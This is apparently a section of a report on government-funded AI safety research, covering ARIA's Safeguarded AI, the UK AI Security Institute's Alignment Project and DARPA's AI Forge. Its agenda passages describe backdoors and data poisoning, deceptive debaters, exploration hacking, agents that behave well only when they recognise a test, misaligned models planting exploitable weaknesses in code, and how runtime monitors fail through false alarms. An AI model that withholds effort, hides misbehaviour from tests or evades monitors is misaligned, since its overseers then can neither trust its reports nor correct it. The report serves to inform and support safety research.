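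Ammann's thesis gives a second, related reason for the change. An international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely to be reached in time. If people will have access to dangerous AI whatever ARIA does, giving careful users a safe alternative does not protect anyone from careless or malicious users. Ammann therefore turned the programme toward what the thesis calls societal resilience, which means using AI to strengthen the systems that hostile users of AI might attack.

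Ammann had worked on the programme since before its launch, and Dalrymple stayed as an adviser, so ARIA's change of course did not come from a new director arriving with different ideas. The second thesis keeps much of the first, including the world models, the certificates and the limit on harm compared with doing nothing. It still lists power grids and medical devices as later goals, with a Simplex arrangement for controlling them. It drops machine learning as a separate area of research and makes cybersecurity the first application.

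### The cybersecurity call

On 20 May 2026, ARIA published *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA planned to give three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify the software, and to pay an independent "Red Team" £2 million to £3 million to attack it. One type of software it sought would protect the network connections of critical infrastructure. In the November interview, Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send signals that once travelled over dedicated wires.

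The teams work in eight-week cycles. Each Blue Team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the Red Team attacks it in the seventh, and in the last week everyone studies the results and chooses a harder target. The Red Team can watch all of the development, much as the HACMS attackers had the source code. But the HACMS attackers had six weeks for each attempt, while ARIA's attackers have one week to attack the work of every Blue Team. ARIA expects its attackers to make up some of the difference by using AI themselves.

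ARIA chose cybersecurity partly because it is urgent. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the agency reports that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, but attackers need only a few that defenders miss. Proof would end this imbalance for the code it covers, because software that can do only what its specification allows has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

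The field also suits proof because it needs a much smaller world model. ARIA limits the claim to "pure cyber", attacks that consist of sending data to a machine. The model then has to describe a processor, a program and the messages an attacker can send, but not the weather or most human behaviour. Even this is not easy, because the behaviour of many processors is described only in manuals that are hundreds of pages long and sometimes ambiguous.

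The restriction to pure cyber leaves out attackers who trick an employee, exploit a wrongly configured system or tamper with software before it reaches the customer. ARIA cites estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so even perfectly verified software would leave most of that cost in place. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter inviting researchers to apply, Ammann also conceded that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system remains hard. The letter also describes HACMS as software that expert attackers could not break, but HACMS's own Red Team reported a less clear-cut result.

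By November 2026 ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The 2024 programme set out to make AI itself safe to use. Containing AI agents is still AI safety in that original sense, but most of the call is about using AI to make other software secure. This shift brought Safeguarded AI much closer to HACMS, which had also verified ordinary code to protect it from hackers.

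### Proofs written by AI

The success of ARIA's approach depends on AI making proofs much less laborious than they were for seL4. By 2025, general-purpose language models could write small programs along with valid proofs. The cybersecurity call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but on only 27% in Lean.

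Within months of the call, the scale of formal verification had increased greatly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published on 22 October, describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Based on the total in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs average almost 1.5 million lines per library, compared with 200,000 lines for the first complete proof of seL4.

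On 10 November, Google DeepMind published proofs about the code that encrypts messages in Signal, a widely used messaging app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), puts the figure at "over three million". Among other things, the proofs establish that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages. They apply to the machine code that a phone's processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

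The amount that people still have to trust is a more useful figure than a proof's length, since a rambling proof may show no more than a short one. In the Signal project, this was about 26,000 lines, comprising specifications and a formal description of the processor. The checker would not catch a mistake in them. At one line in 250, the trusted part is small compared with the proof, but it is longer than all of seL4's code, and experts have to read it carefully. Ammann had anticipated this, and one part of the programme now studies how people can review specifications as fast as AI produces proofs.

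Cheap proofs remove much of the objection that formal verification costs too much to use widely, but they do not make a world model more accurate. The Signal proofs rest on a description of a processor, which engineers designed and can document. A gatekeeper for a power grid would require an equally reliable description of storms, ageing cables and customers. If the model understates how often a battery loses charge, a proof based on it will be wrong by the same amount, whatever its length.

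## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

Britain also funds AI safety through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the government. In July 2025, a year after work began on Safeguarded AI, AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on AI systems that might pursue harmful aims of their own. Control theory and formal verification are almost absent from the project, although they had a large part in the NSF and ARIA programmes. This suggests that the defence programmes did not set the pattern for public funding of AI safety in general.

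### Money, partners and selection

The fund began with over £15 million. OpenAI and Microsoft pledged more at the AI Impact Summit in early 2026, according to the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants, puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

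UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists 15 partners in the fund, including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, ARIA, and four technology companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of the others are philanthropic funders and investors, and none of the 15 is a defence agency. The companies are paying for research that could expose problems in their own products, but AISI mentions no role for them in its account of how it chose the projects.

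AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won grants, about one in 13 of the original applications. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000. AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

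### The research agenda by discipline

The two aims in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* are to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. AISI wrote the agenda as questions for particular disciplines so that newcomers could go straight to the relevant part. AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 areas and explains that the institute deliberately chose ones it thought AI safety researchers underrated.

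| Discipline | Research areas | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | Information theory and cryptography; computational complexity theory | When can anyone detect a backdoor hidden in a model? |
| Economics | Economic theory and game theory | What rules would lead a deceptive model to reveal more of what it knows? |
| Cognitive science | Cognitive science | How can people who make systematic errors supervise a model that knows more than they do? |
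| Machine learning, mainly theory | Learning theory; probabilistic methods | Which training choices make deception more likely? |
| Machine learning, mainly experiments | Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning; interpretability; benchmark design and evaluation; post-training and elicitation; AI control | Can training remove misbehaviour that researchers planted on purpose? |
| Control theory | None | None |
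| Formal verification | None | None |

The grouping is approximate, because learning theory belongs to theoretical computer science as much as to machine learning. AI control, which means containing untrusted models, is a separate subject from control theory. Interpretability has its own area, whereas DARPA left it out of Assured Autonomy and NSF made it optional.

UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* includes work on backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor that nobody can detect in practice, if a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe. Their method needs a network with an unusual structure, and AISI wants to know whether a more general method exists. Counting failure-free trials would be little help against such a backdoor, because the trials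 would include the trigger only by luck.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites a 2015 result by Carroll about an employer who does not know everything a worker could do. The employer's best contract is linear, such as one that pays the worker a fixed share of the output. The proof assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer, which rules out sabotage. AISI wants to know what the best arrangement would be without that assumption, because a capable AI system might be able to cause such harm.

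The grants that AISI and the winners have described are similarly varied:

- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two economists whose papers AISI cites in the agenda, are studying incentives for AI systems and the effects of designing a system to forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training procedure whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict.
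- Two other grants went to Stanford teams, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. One is for a mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned system, and the other is for a study of what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.
- The ELLIS Institute received two years' funding for five researchers to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them.
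- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also advises the Alignment Project.

None of these six projects is mainly about control theory or verification, but they are only a tenth of the total, so AISI may have funded such work among the rest.

### Debate between AI systems

Much of the agenda concerns scalable oversight, the problem of rewarding a model correctly when its work is too hard for people to judge. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as one solution. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a person decides which gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

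Complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires, can show how a weak judge might reach correct verdicts about much stronger debaters. Suppose that an AI claims a log of 1,048,576 lines records exactly 5,000 faults, and that the judge has time to read only one line. The debate could go as follows:

1. The first debater divides the log in half and states how many faults each half contains. If the two numbers do not add up to 5,000, it loses.
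2. The second debater chooses the half whose number it disputes.
3. They repeat the process with that half. After 20 rounds a single line remains, and the judge reads it.

If the original total is false, the number for at least one half must also be false, so an honest opponent can follow the error down to a single line and win. If the total is true and the first debater is honest, every number is true and the opponent cannot win. In either case, the judge checks only 20 additions and reads one line.

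Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. Researchers believe these problems include many that the judge could not solve alone.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* cites OpenAI experiments in which people debated each other. Malicious debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are hard to find. For example, a debater might support a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. An honest opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong, and a random guess would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

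In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate to avoid this problem. The prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover then chooses a smaller claim whose probability it disputes, and the debate continues on that claim. The estimator no longer has to find the wrong step. In the example, it could give every step a probability of 99.9%, and a prover that cannot locate the flaw could not choose a step to its advantage.

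This works only if the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change it much. A conclusion that depends on a chain of 1,000 independent steps is not stable. If every step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each is 99.9% likely, the probability that they all hold is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Independent evidence makes a conclusion more stable. If three independent witnesses are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, and lowering each witness to 89.9% reduces this only to 97.1%. But if all three copied the same source, the majority is right only 90% of the time. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* warns that an AI could make people overconfident by supplying many pieces of evidence that only look independent, and the institute wants methods for telling whether evidence is independent.

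### Obstacles to a guarantee

According to the theorem for prover-estimator debate, the prover's claims are correct most of the time in equilibrium, when neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* acknowledges that this guarantee applies to a real model only if training comes close enough to the equilibrium, and that training could stop somewhere else.

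A model could also cause this failure strategically, by withholding its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them. This is called exploration hacking. For example, one debater might see a flaw in the other's argument and not mention it. AISI wants a form of debate that provably prevents exploration hacking.

Another difficulty is that the estimator needs more computing power than the prover. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially. AISI thinks this is probably unavoidable in general, but hopes that natural extra assumptions would allow a faster algorithm.

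The human judge is a weakness too, since a debater could learn to exploit errors that most people make. This is largely why the agenda includes cognitive science. AISI suggests experiments on whether judgments improve when judges discuss a case first, take longer, or have their answers weighted by how confident they are.

Experimental support for debate was weak when AISI wrote the agenda. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* cites two 2024 papers as evidence that good results were hard to get in debates longer than two turns. The models in those experiments were far weaker than today's, so the results are weak evidence of whether debate would work now. Nobody had yet tested the prover-estimator version of debate.

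### Guarantees about training and guarantees about operation

A debate theorem and a Simplex proof both offer assurance about an untrusted AI system, but they rely on different knowledge. The Simplex proof requires known unsafe states and equations of motion. The debate theorem requires neither, so it might apply to a chatbot. It concerns what training will produce in a model whose aims are unknown, and it depends on assumptions about training, the judge and the evidence that are harder to check than a car's brakes.

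Engineers can check a machine's barrier certificate before anyone uses the machine. Debate training produces no comparable certificate, so somebody would still have to show that a particular AI model had reached the equilibrium. The agenda does include research on "heuristic arguments", which software could check like proofs, but which could rest on assumptions such as two quantities being unrelated. These arguments might support claims about a model's internal structure or the probability of a rare failure, though with less certainty than a proof.

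Even a model that reached the equilibrium would sometimes be wrong. If it errs once in 10,000 decisions and makes 50,000 a day, it makes five errors a day on average. That may be acceptable for research advice that people check, but not where one error could be catastrophic. AISI asks whether anyone can limit what a system can do in those cases. On an aircraft, a runtime monitor imposes such limits, so engineers could combine the two approaches wherever they can define the dangerous actions.

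A model with harmful aims creates a further problem for specifications. An aircraft can follow many slightly different paths within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and it makes no difference which one it takes. But if many programs would do a job, a misaligned model writing the software could choose one with a weakness it can use later. AISI calls this the exploitable search problem. A proof that the program meets its specification would not rule out the weakness if the specification allowed it. AISI proposes making the model choose among acceptable answers in a way that serves no hidden aim, for example at random.

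### Links to defence research and safety engineering

AISI does not mention defence programmes, safety engineering or assurance cases in its overview of the agenda, its detailed questions for six of the 11 areas, or its announcement of the grants. The few terms it shares with defence programmes are weak evidence of influence. AISI wants "high-assurance alignment", and "high-assurance" is also in the full name of HACMS, but the term is common in computer security. AISI also asks whether researchers need "continuous feedback control", but to steer a training run rather than a vehicle.

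The project's closest link to safety engineering is the way AISI's own alignment team works. In its research agenda, the team plans to develop "safety case sketches", which are unfinished assurance cases. It uses them mainly to find gaps in proposals such as debate, and expects to turn many of those gaps into problems for established disciplines. Safety cases were common in British industry, including nuclear power and railways, long before Assured Autonomy, so their use here is not evidence of DARPA's influence.

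Formal verification has a supporting role. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) invited users of the proof language Lean to a meeting in London and described two ways they could help, neither of which involves verifying a trained model. They could verify the software on which AI safety depends, much as HACMS verified aircraft software, or formalise mathematical results about safety.

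The interest in proof comes more directly from theoretical computer science. Two of the UK AISI project's expert advisers, Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praise its search for "provable guarantees" of alignment. In the 1980s Goldwasser helped invent interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Debate develops that idea.

Debate came to AISI from the AI industry. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming a research director at the institute. AISI explains that some parts of the agenda are more detailed than others largely because of what its staff and collaborators had already worked on. As at DARPA, the writers' backgrounds affected which disciplines the call addressed most fully.

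Irving has since announced, in *Reflections on AISI*, that he is moving to California to start a non-profit organisation, now called Resolution. It argues that alignment research has had no large organisation devoted to theory. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the funder has committed $108 million to Resolution, with another $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is NSF's partner in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The committed sum alone is roughly three times the size of the Alignment Project's entire first round.

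## AI Forge: DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund safety research together

In June 2026 the US government announced AI Forge, a programme of university research on making AI understandable, controllable and secure. DARPA leads the programme, which it developed jointly with NSF. Britain's Alignment Project, by contrast, has no defence agency among its partners. Interpretability, which was optional in NSF's 2023 call, is one of AI Forge's three main subjects.

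### From one sentence to a programme

AI Forge began as a recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan proposed that DARPA lead a programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The programme's first research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, quotes the recommendation in a footnote and takes its three subjects, called thrusts, from it.

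The plan's reason for this research was partly military. Developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use where lives are at stake. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* notes that the plan could recommend actions but not order them, and that it presented AI as a race for global dominance, with China as the main rival.

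The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) had already urged the White House science office and NSF to make AI assurance and security research a priority in the plan, and had mentioned DARPA as an agency with relevant expertise. That proposal may have influenced the plan, but the idea could also have come from the research on explanation and adversarial robustness that DARPA had funded for years.

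### Who runs it and what it costs

Matthew Marge manages the programme at DARPA. NSF takes part through its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships, and NSF's *AI Forge* refers readers to DARPA for more information. CAISI helped guide the agenda. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, probably because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, that order requires NSF to use the term "super intelligence".

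The non-profit Riverside Research administers the forum through which universities apply, and the company GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command. NSF and CAISI are the only sponsors from outside defence and intelligence.

A university can submit one five-page abstract per cycle, on one challenge. A Governing Council, whose members the site does not list, chooses which teams may pitch their ideas and then picks the winners. Each project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

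DARPA expected to make several awards a year, of $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information from universities. Projects in the first cycle were limited to $1.5 million each. Neither DARPA's announcement nor its agenda gives a total budget. Five awards at the first-cycle limit would total $7.5 million before computing costs, less than half of Assured Autonomy's fiscal 2019 funding.

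These rules may affect which disciplines get funded as much as the agenda does. A university with strong groups in both formal methods and interpretability has to choose between them in each cycle. One year is also short for basic research, and NSF's earlier safety grants lasted three or four years. Short projects suit teams that already have a working method and need computing power to try it on a larger model.

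Nearly 130 universities answered the request for information, and GovSignals later listed 129 participating institutions. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed. When the site still used CAISI's old name, it showed no active projects or published results, so AI Forge can so far be judged only by its plans.

### How companies and agencies set the agenda

DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. It does not name the companies. DARPA describes the research challenges as the participants' consensus, also informed by conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan.

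Neither the agenda nor the request for information lists a university among the participants. DARPA published both documents on the same day and used the request to ask universities to describe their expertise and rank the three thrusts by interest. Academics may have influenced the agenda indirectly, through NSF or through the published research that the challenges clearly draw on. But neither document gives universities a formal role in choosing the questions. In NSF's 2023 call, by contrast, applicants chose the system they would study and defined what safety meant for it.

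The companies had useful knowledge to offer because they can see problems in their largest models that outsiders cannot. They also sell those models to the government. On its *AI Forge* programme page, DARPA tells companies that taking part will "expand national security credibility" and let them help shape how future systems are verified. Jam Kraprayoon, of the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), had wanted the Pentagon to supplement vendor-led evaluations with outside experts. University teams could fill that role, but they would be working on questions the vendors had helped choose.

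### The 15 challenges

The table uses DARPA's headings. The last column lists the main field each challenge draws on, though several draw on more than one. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can do.

| Thrust | Challenge | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Scaling causal interpretability for predictive diagnostics | Machine learning |
| Interpretability | Black-box analysis of long-horizon failures | Safety engineering |
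| Interpretability | Automated interpretability at scale | Machine learning |
| Interpretability | Agentic AI interpretability for auditable autonomy | Machine learning |
| Interpretability | Evaluation of AI systems for scientific discovery | Machine learning |
| Control | Verifiable steerability of AI models | Machine learning |
| Control | AI provenance for agile and reliable deployment | Computer security |
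| Control | Secure sandboxing for agentic AI | Computer security |
| Control | Operational runtime control and automated intervention | Safety engineering |
| Control | Predictive evaluation for mission assurance | Safety engineering |
| Robustness | Resilience to training data compromise | Machine learning |
| Robustness | Defending interactive AI from adaptive adversaries | Computer security |
| Robustness | Active defence protocols for multi-agent systems | Computer security |
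| Robustness | Hardening continual learning systems | Machine learning |
| Robustness | Credible benchmarking for adversarial robustness | Computer security |

By this count, seven of the challenges come from machine learning, five from computer security and three from safety engineering. Much of this work concerns adversaries, a subject NSF's 2023 call excluded.

### Two meanings of "control"

DARPA uses "AI control" for techniques that make AI systems "reliably execute human intent", which is a different subject from control theory. An autopilot that holds a steady course to the wrong airport meets the standards of control theory but does not carry out the pilot's intent. A language model may do what its user wants even though nobody can write equations of motion for it.

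The Action Plan's phrase "AI control systems" was likely to cause confusion, because engineers use "control system" for the equipment that steers aircraft and runs power stations. AI safety researchers, including those at Britain's AI Security Institute, also use "AI control" more narrowly, to mean containing a model they do not trust. AI Forge's control thrust covers containment, but also training models to be more dependable and recording where their parts came from. Control engineers could help with runtime intervention, but none of the 15 challenges is mainly about control theory or formally verifying a trained network.

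### Ideas from machine learning

DARPA's first interpretability challenge is to find what causes a network's outputs, because many existing methods find only correlations. Suppose a network labels 100 pictures as trucks, and a unit inside it is active for 95 of them. The unit may produce the label, or it may respond to something that usually appears with trucks, such as a road. To test this, researchers can switch the unit off and run the same pictures again. The unit helps cause the labels if 90 of them change, but mostly does not if only two do.

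This test can still mislead when two units do the same job, because switching off either one alone changes nothing, even though together they determine the answer. DARPA also wants to predict how such mechanisms will behave under stress, which a test on ordinary pictures cannot show.

Experts do much of this work by hand, so another challenge is to automate it. Software that does this could mislead operators with fluent explanations that do not match what the model did. One way to check an explanation is to test whether people who have read it can predict the model's answers to new inputs better than people who have not.

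The first control challenge concerns two ways a model can fail to do what people intended. In goal misspecification, the developers reward the wrong thing. In goal misgeneralisation, the model performs well in training but pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, like the delivery robot that went to the lift instead of the reception desk. DARPA wants models that recognise the limits of their competence and ask a person for guidance when the stakes are high.

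Whether that works depends on how well a model estimates its own uncertainty. Suppose a mistake takes 1,000 minutes to fix and a question takes up 5 minutes of someone's time. The model should then act without asking only if the chance of a mistake is below 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If it estimates the chance at 0.1%, it acts, with an estimated average loss of one minute. If the true chance is 5%, the average loss is 50 minutes, ten times as long as a question takes. Goal misgeneralisation makes such errors likely, because a model that has learned the wrong goal may estimate very little uncertainty about how to achieve it.

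DARPA wants this behaviour built into the model and calls guardrails around a model brittle. CLARA reflects the same preference, but it builds in logical rules, while AI Forge suggests further training, changes to a model's internal representations, and better measures of uncertainty.

Machine-learning researchers also study poisoned training data, in which an attacker plants examples that create a backdoor. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that data from the whole internet is clean, and notes that even a small, fixed number of bad files can enable an attack. It therefore asks for ways to limit how much suspect data can influence a model.

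One known method for classifiers, which DARPA does not mention, illustrates such a limit. Developers split the data into 101 separate parts, train one model on each and let the models vote. A poisoned file is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the vote is 70 to 31, 19 poisoned files could reduce the majority to 51 to 50 but could not overturn it, while 20 could. This limit is proven and holds however cleverly the attacker wrote the files. However, each model learns from only about 1% of the data, which would badly weaken a large language model.

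### Ideas from safety engineering

The last control challenge is to produce evidence for an assurance case. Some of it would come from testing an AI agent, and some from monitoring, containment and interpretability. DARPA also wants estimates of the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, as well as of average performance.

An AI agent may recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty that does not arise with an aircraft's brakes. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one of every 1,000 tasks it believes to be real and never in a task it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see one failure in 10,000 trials and underestimate the danger tenfold. More trials would make them more confident of the wrong figure. DARPA's suggested remedies include tests that keep changing and sudden disruptions to the agent's surroundings. These should help to the extent that the agent cannot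 tell a staged disruption from a real one.

Runtime intervention comes from the same tradition as Simplex. But a monitor for an AI agent cannot calculate which states are recoverable, so it has to infer them from patterns of behaviour and will sometimes be wrong.

False alarms are a serious obstacle when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless actions. DARPA wants intervention that does not degrade the mission, but an operator who got 100 false alarms a day would soon be tempted to switch the monitor off.

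Two other challenges resemble established practice in aviation. DARPA wants reliable records, like those from a flight recorder, that let investigators find the cause of failures that emerge only after a long series of steps. It also wants to be able to trace the provenance of every component of a system, including code that another AI wrote. Vanderbilt's toolchain in Assured Autonomy kept comparable records of data and network versions, but its engineers trained their own networks. Users of a commercial model may know little about how the company trained it.

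### The revised agenda

DARPA promised in its announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), to revisit the challenges every six months. By October 2026, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for the second cycle, grouped into four thrusts instead of three.

The new thrust, AI assurance, has two challenges. One is to maintain "defensible mission assurance over time", which includes justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change. DARPA had proposed nearly the same thing in 2017 and called it continual assurance. The other challenge is to check scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which was previously listed under interpretability.

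The control thrust now has a separate challenge on AI that carries out research and experiments by itself, which appeared in the first agenda mainly as an example of why agents need containing. The robustness thrust also emphasises recovery more, with a challenge on keeping AI secure and available through an attack or disruption. The revision came before the programme had published any results, so it presumably reflects the sponsors' changing priorities and the pace of AI progress more than anything the universities had found.

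### Whether a defence agency should lead

The main argument for having a defence agency lead is that nobody else will pay for the work. DARPA argues that national security requires AI that can act faster than people can supervise it, work with old equipment and meet strict certification standards. Companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate profit. Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the programme when the Action Plan appeared and hoped it would take on neglected subjects such as interactions between AI agents. The 2026 agenda included a challenge on multi-agent systems.

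This argument is stronger for some challenges than for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that works across several levels of secrecy without mixing up the data. But any company that sells AI agents has good reason to make them follow instructions and resist attack. DARPA would reply that AI Forge funds basic research that companies could take up later, which is plausible but hard to test until there are results.

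In DARPA's announcement, Marge says that companies have the large models and computing power, whereas universities do deep research and train future specialists. Some research needs both, so AI Forge is meant to give academics access to models and computing that they could not otherwise afford.

How much this helps will depend on the kind of access teams get. GovSignals tells applicants that the first cycle provides cloud services, and asks them to estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. Credits that only let a team query a model would be enough for black-box analysis. Switching off units inside a network requires its weights, and if companies do not share them, a team that wants to do this will have to use a model whose weights are public.

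A defence lead may also make the armed forces more likely to use the research. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that reproduces a letter from Marge, makes this point in its introduction and calls the programme a crucial step toward getting alignment research into government and military systems.

The opposing concern is that military needs will narrow what counts as safety. Oliver Guest and O'Brien, also writing for IAPS in July 2025, argued that the Action Plan's focus on winning a race with China downplays a danger both countries share: powerful AI systems that no human controls. They suggested that the two governments might have to agree on common guardrails. They criticised the plan's framing, not DARPA's role, and O'Brien supported the DARPA programme. But the same framing could affect which safety questions a defence-led programme studies.

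In the challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use, DARPA states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make the practice secure. A safety engineer would normally treat whether a system should keep learning in the field as an open question, since each update can invalidate the evidence that the system was safe, but the sponsors have answered it before the research begins. Several other challenges require safeguards that do not reduce mission performance, which could rule out a safer but slower design.

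DARPA's definition of control is also narrow because it covers only whether AI does what its operator intends, not whether the intention is acceptable. A system that reliably carried out an order to attack civilians would meet the definition. The research relies on separate safeguards, the law of war and military discipline, to prevent such orders. None of the 15 challenges concerns harm to ordinary users of a chatbot, or decisions in health care and criminal justice, which were among the examples in NSF's 2023 call.

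However, the technical agenda is much broader than the concern suggests. It includes deception, goal drift, models that detect when they are being tested, and human control over more capable future systems. People who worry about AI escaping human control study the same problems, and a method for detecting deception in a military planning agent might work just as well on a commercial one.

Whether civilians benefit will then depend largely on whether the research is published. AI Forge funds fundamental research and expects teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. DARPA's SABER programme, by contrast, required senior team members to hold security clearances. In NSF's announcement, the agency's Erwin Gianchandani said he expects AI Forge to benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans".

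AI Forge shares its results more widely than it recruits. Project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign nationals need approval before they can join the pitch. Many researchers who could use the programme's tools were therefore ineligible to lead the projects that built them. Britain's Alignment Project, by contrast, received applications from 42 countries.

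## How researchers and ideas moved from defence projects to civilian grants

AI Forge is a formal partnership between DARPA and NSF, but NSF's 2023 programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, had no formal tie to DARPA. If DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme influenced it, that probably happened through researchers funded by both agencies, officials who knew the DARPA programme, or vocabulary that had spread from it.

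### Researchers with both kinds of grant

Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, so acknowledgements can show who worked under an Assured Autonomy contract before winning an NSF grant. NSF announced its 11 awards by university, without naming investigators. University announcements and the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda for the investigators' meeting in February 2025, identify 17 people on nine of the projects.

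The overlap is clearest in the project shared by the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley. Its three investigators, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of Pennsylvania and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley, had all worked with Assured Autonomy money. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019), which Matni and Recht wrote with Sarah Dean and Vickie Ye, acknowledges the programme. So does *Reach-SDP* (2020), a paper on reachability analysis that Pappas co-wrote.

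Three more people are probable matches. Osbert Bastani, who works on Pennsylvania's other project, co-wrote *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) under a DARPA contract whose number ends in 0090. The paper does not name the programme, but it was probably Assured Autonomy, because Pennsylvania had a team in that programme and two of its other contracts had numbers ending in 0089 (listed in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, 2022) and 0092 (HRL's). Dung Hoang Tran and Weiming Xiang, of the Nebraska–Augusta project, co-wrote *NNV* (2020), which introduced the verification tool that Vanderbilt used in Assured Autonomy.

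| Link to Assured Autonomy | Investigators on the 2023 awards |
|---|---|
| Documented (3) | Matni, Pappas, Recht |
| Probable (3) | Bastani, Tran, Xiang |
| None found (11) | Alur, Behl, Hovakimyan, Hsieh, Jayaraman, Jin, Li, Shenlong Wang, Xiaofeng Wang, Wong, Yu |

All the documented matches are on one project. Its grant could be at most $800,000, about 7% of the $10.9 million that NSF awarded. Including the two projects with probable matches raises the share to at most 35%.

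These figures could be too low. The count includes no names from Princeton or Harvard, and the agenda omits some investigators on other projects. A missing acknowledgement is also weak evidence that someone had no DARPA money. For example, Rajeev Alur wrote *Verisig* (2018) with Pappas and others at Pennsylvania, and its acknowledgements thank colleagues but name no funder.

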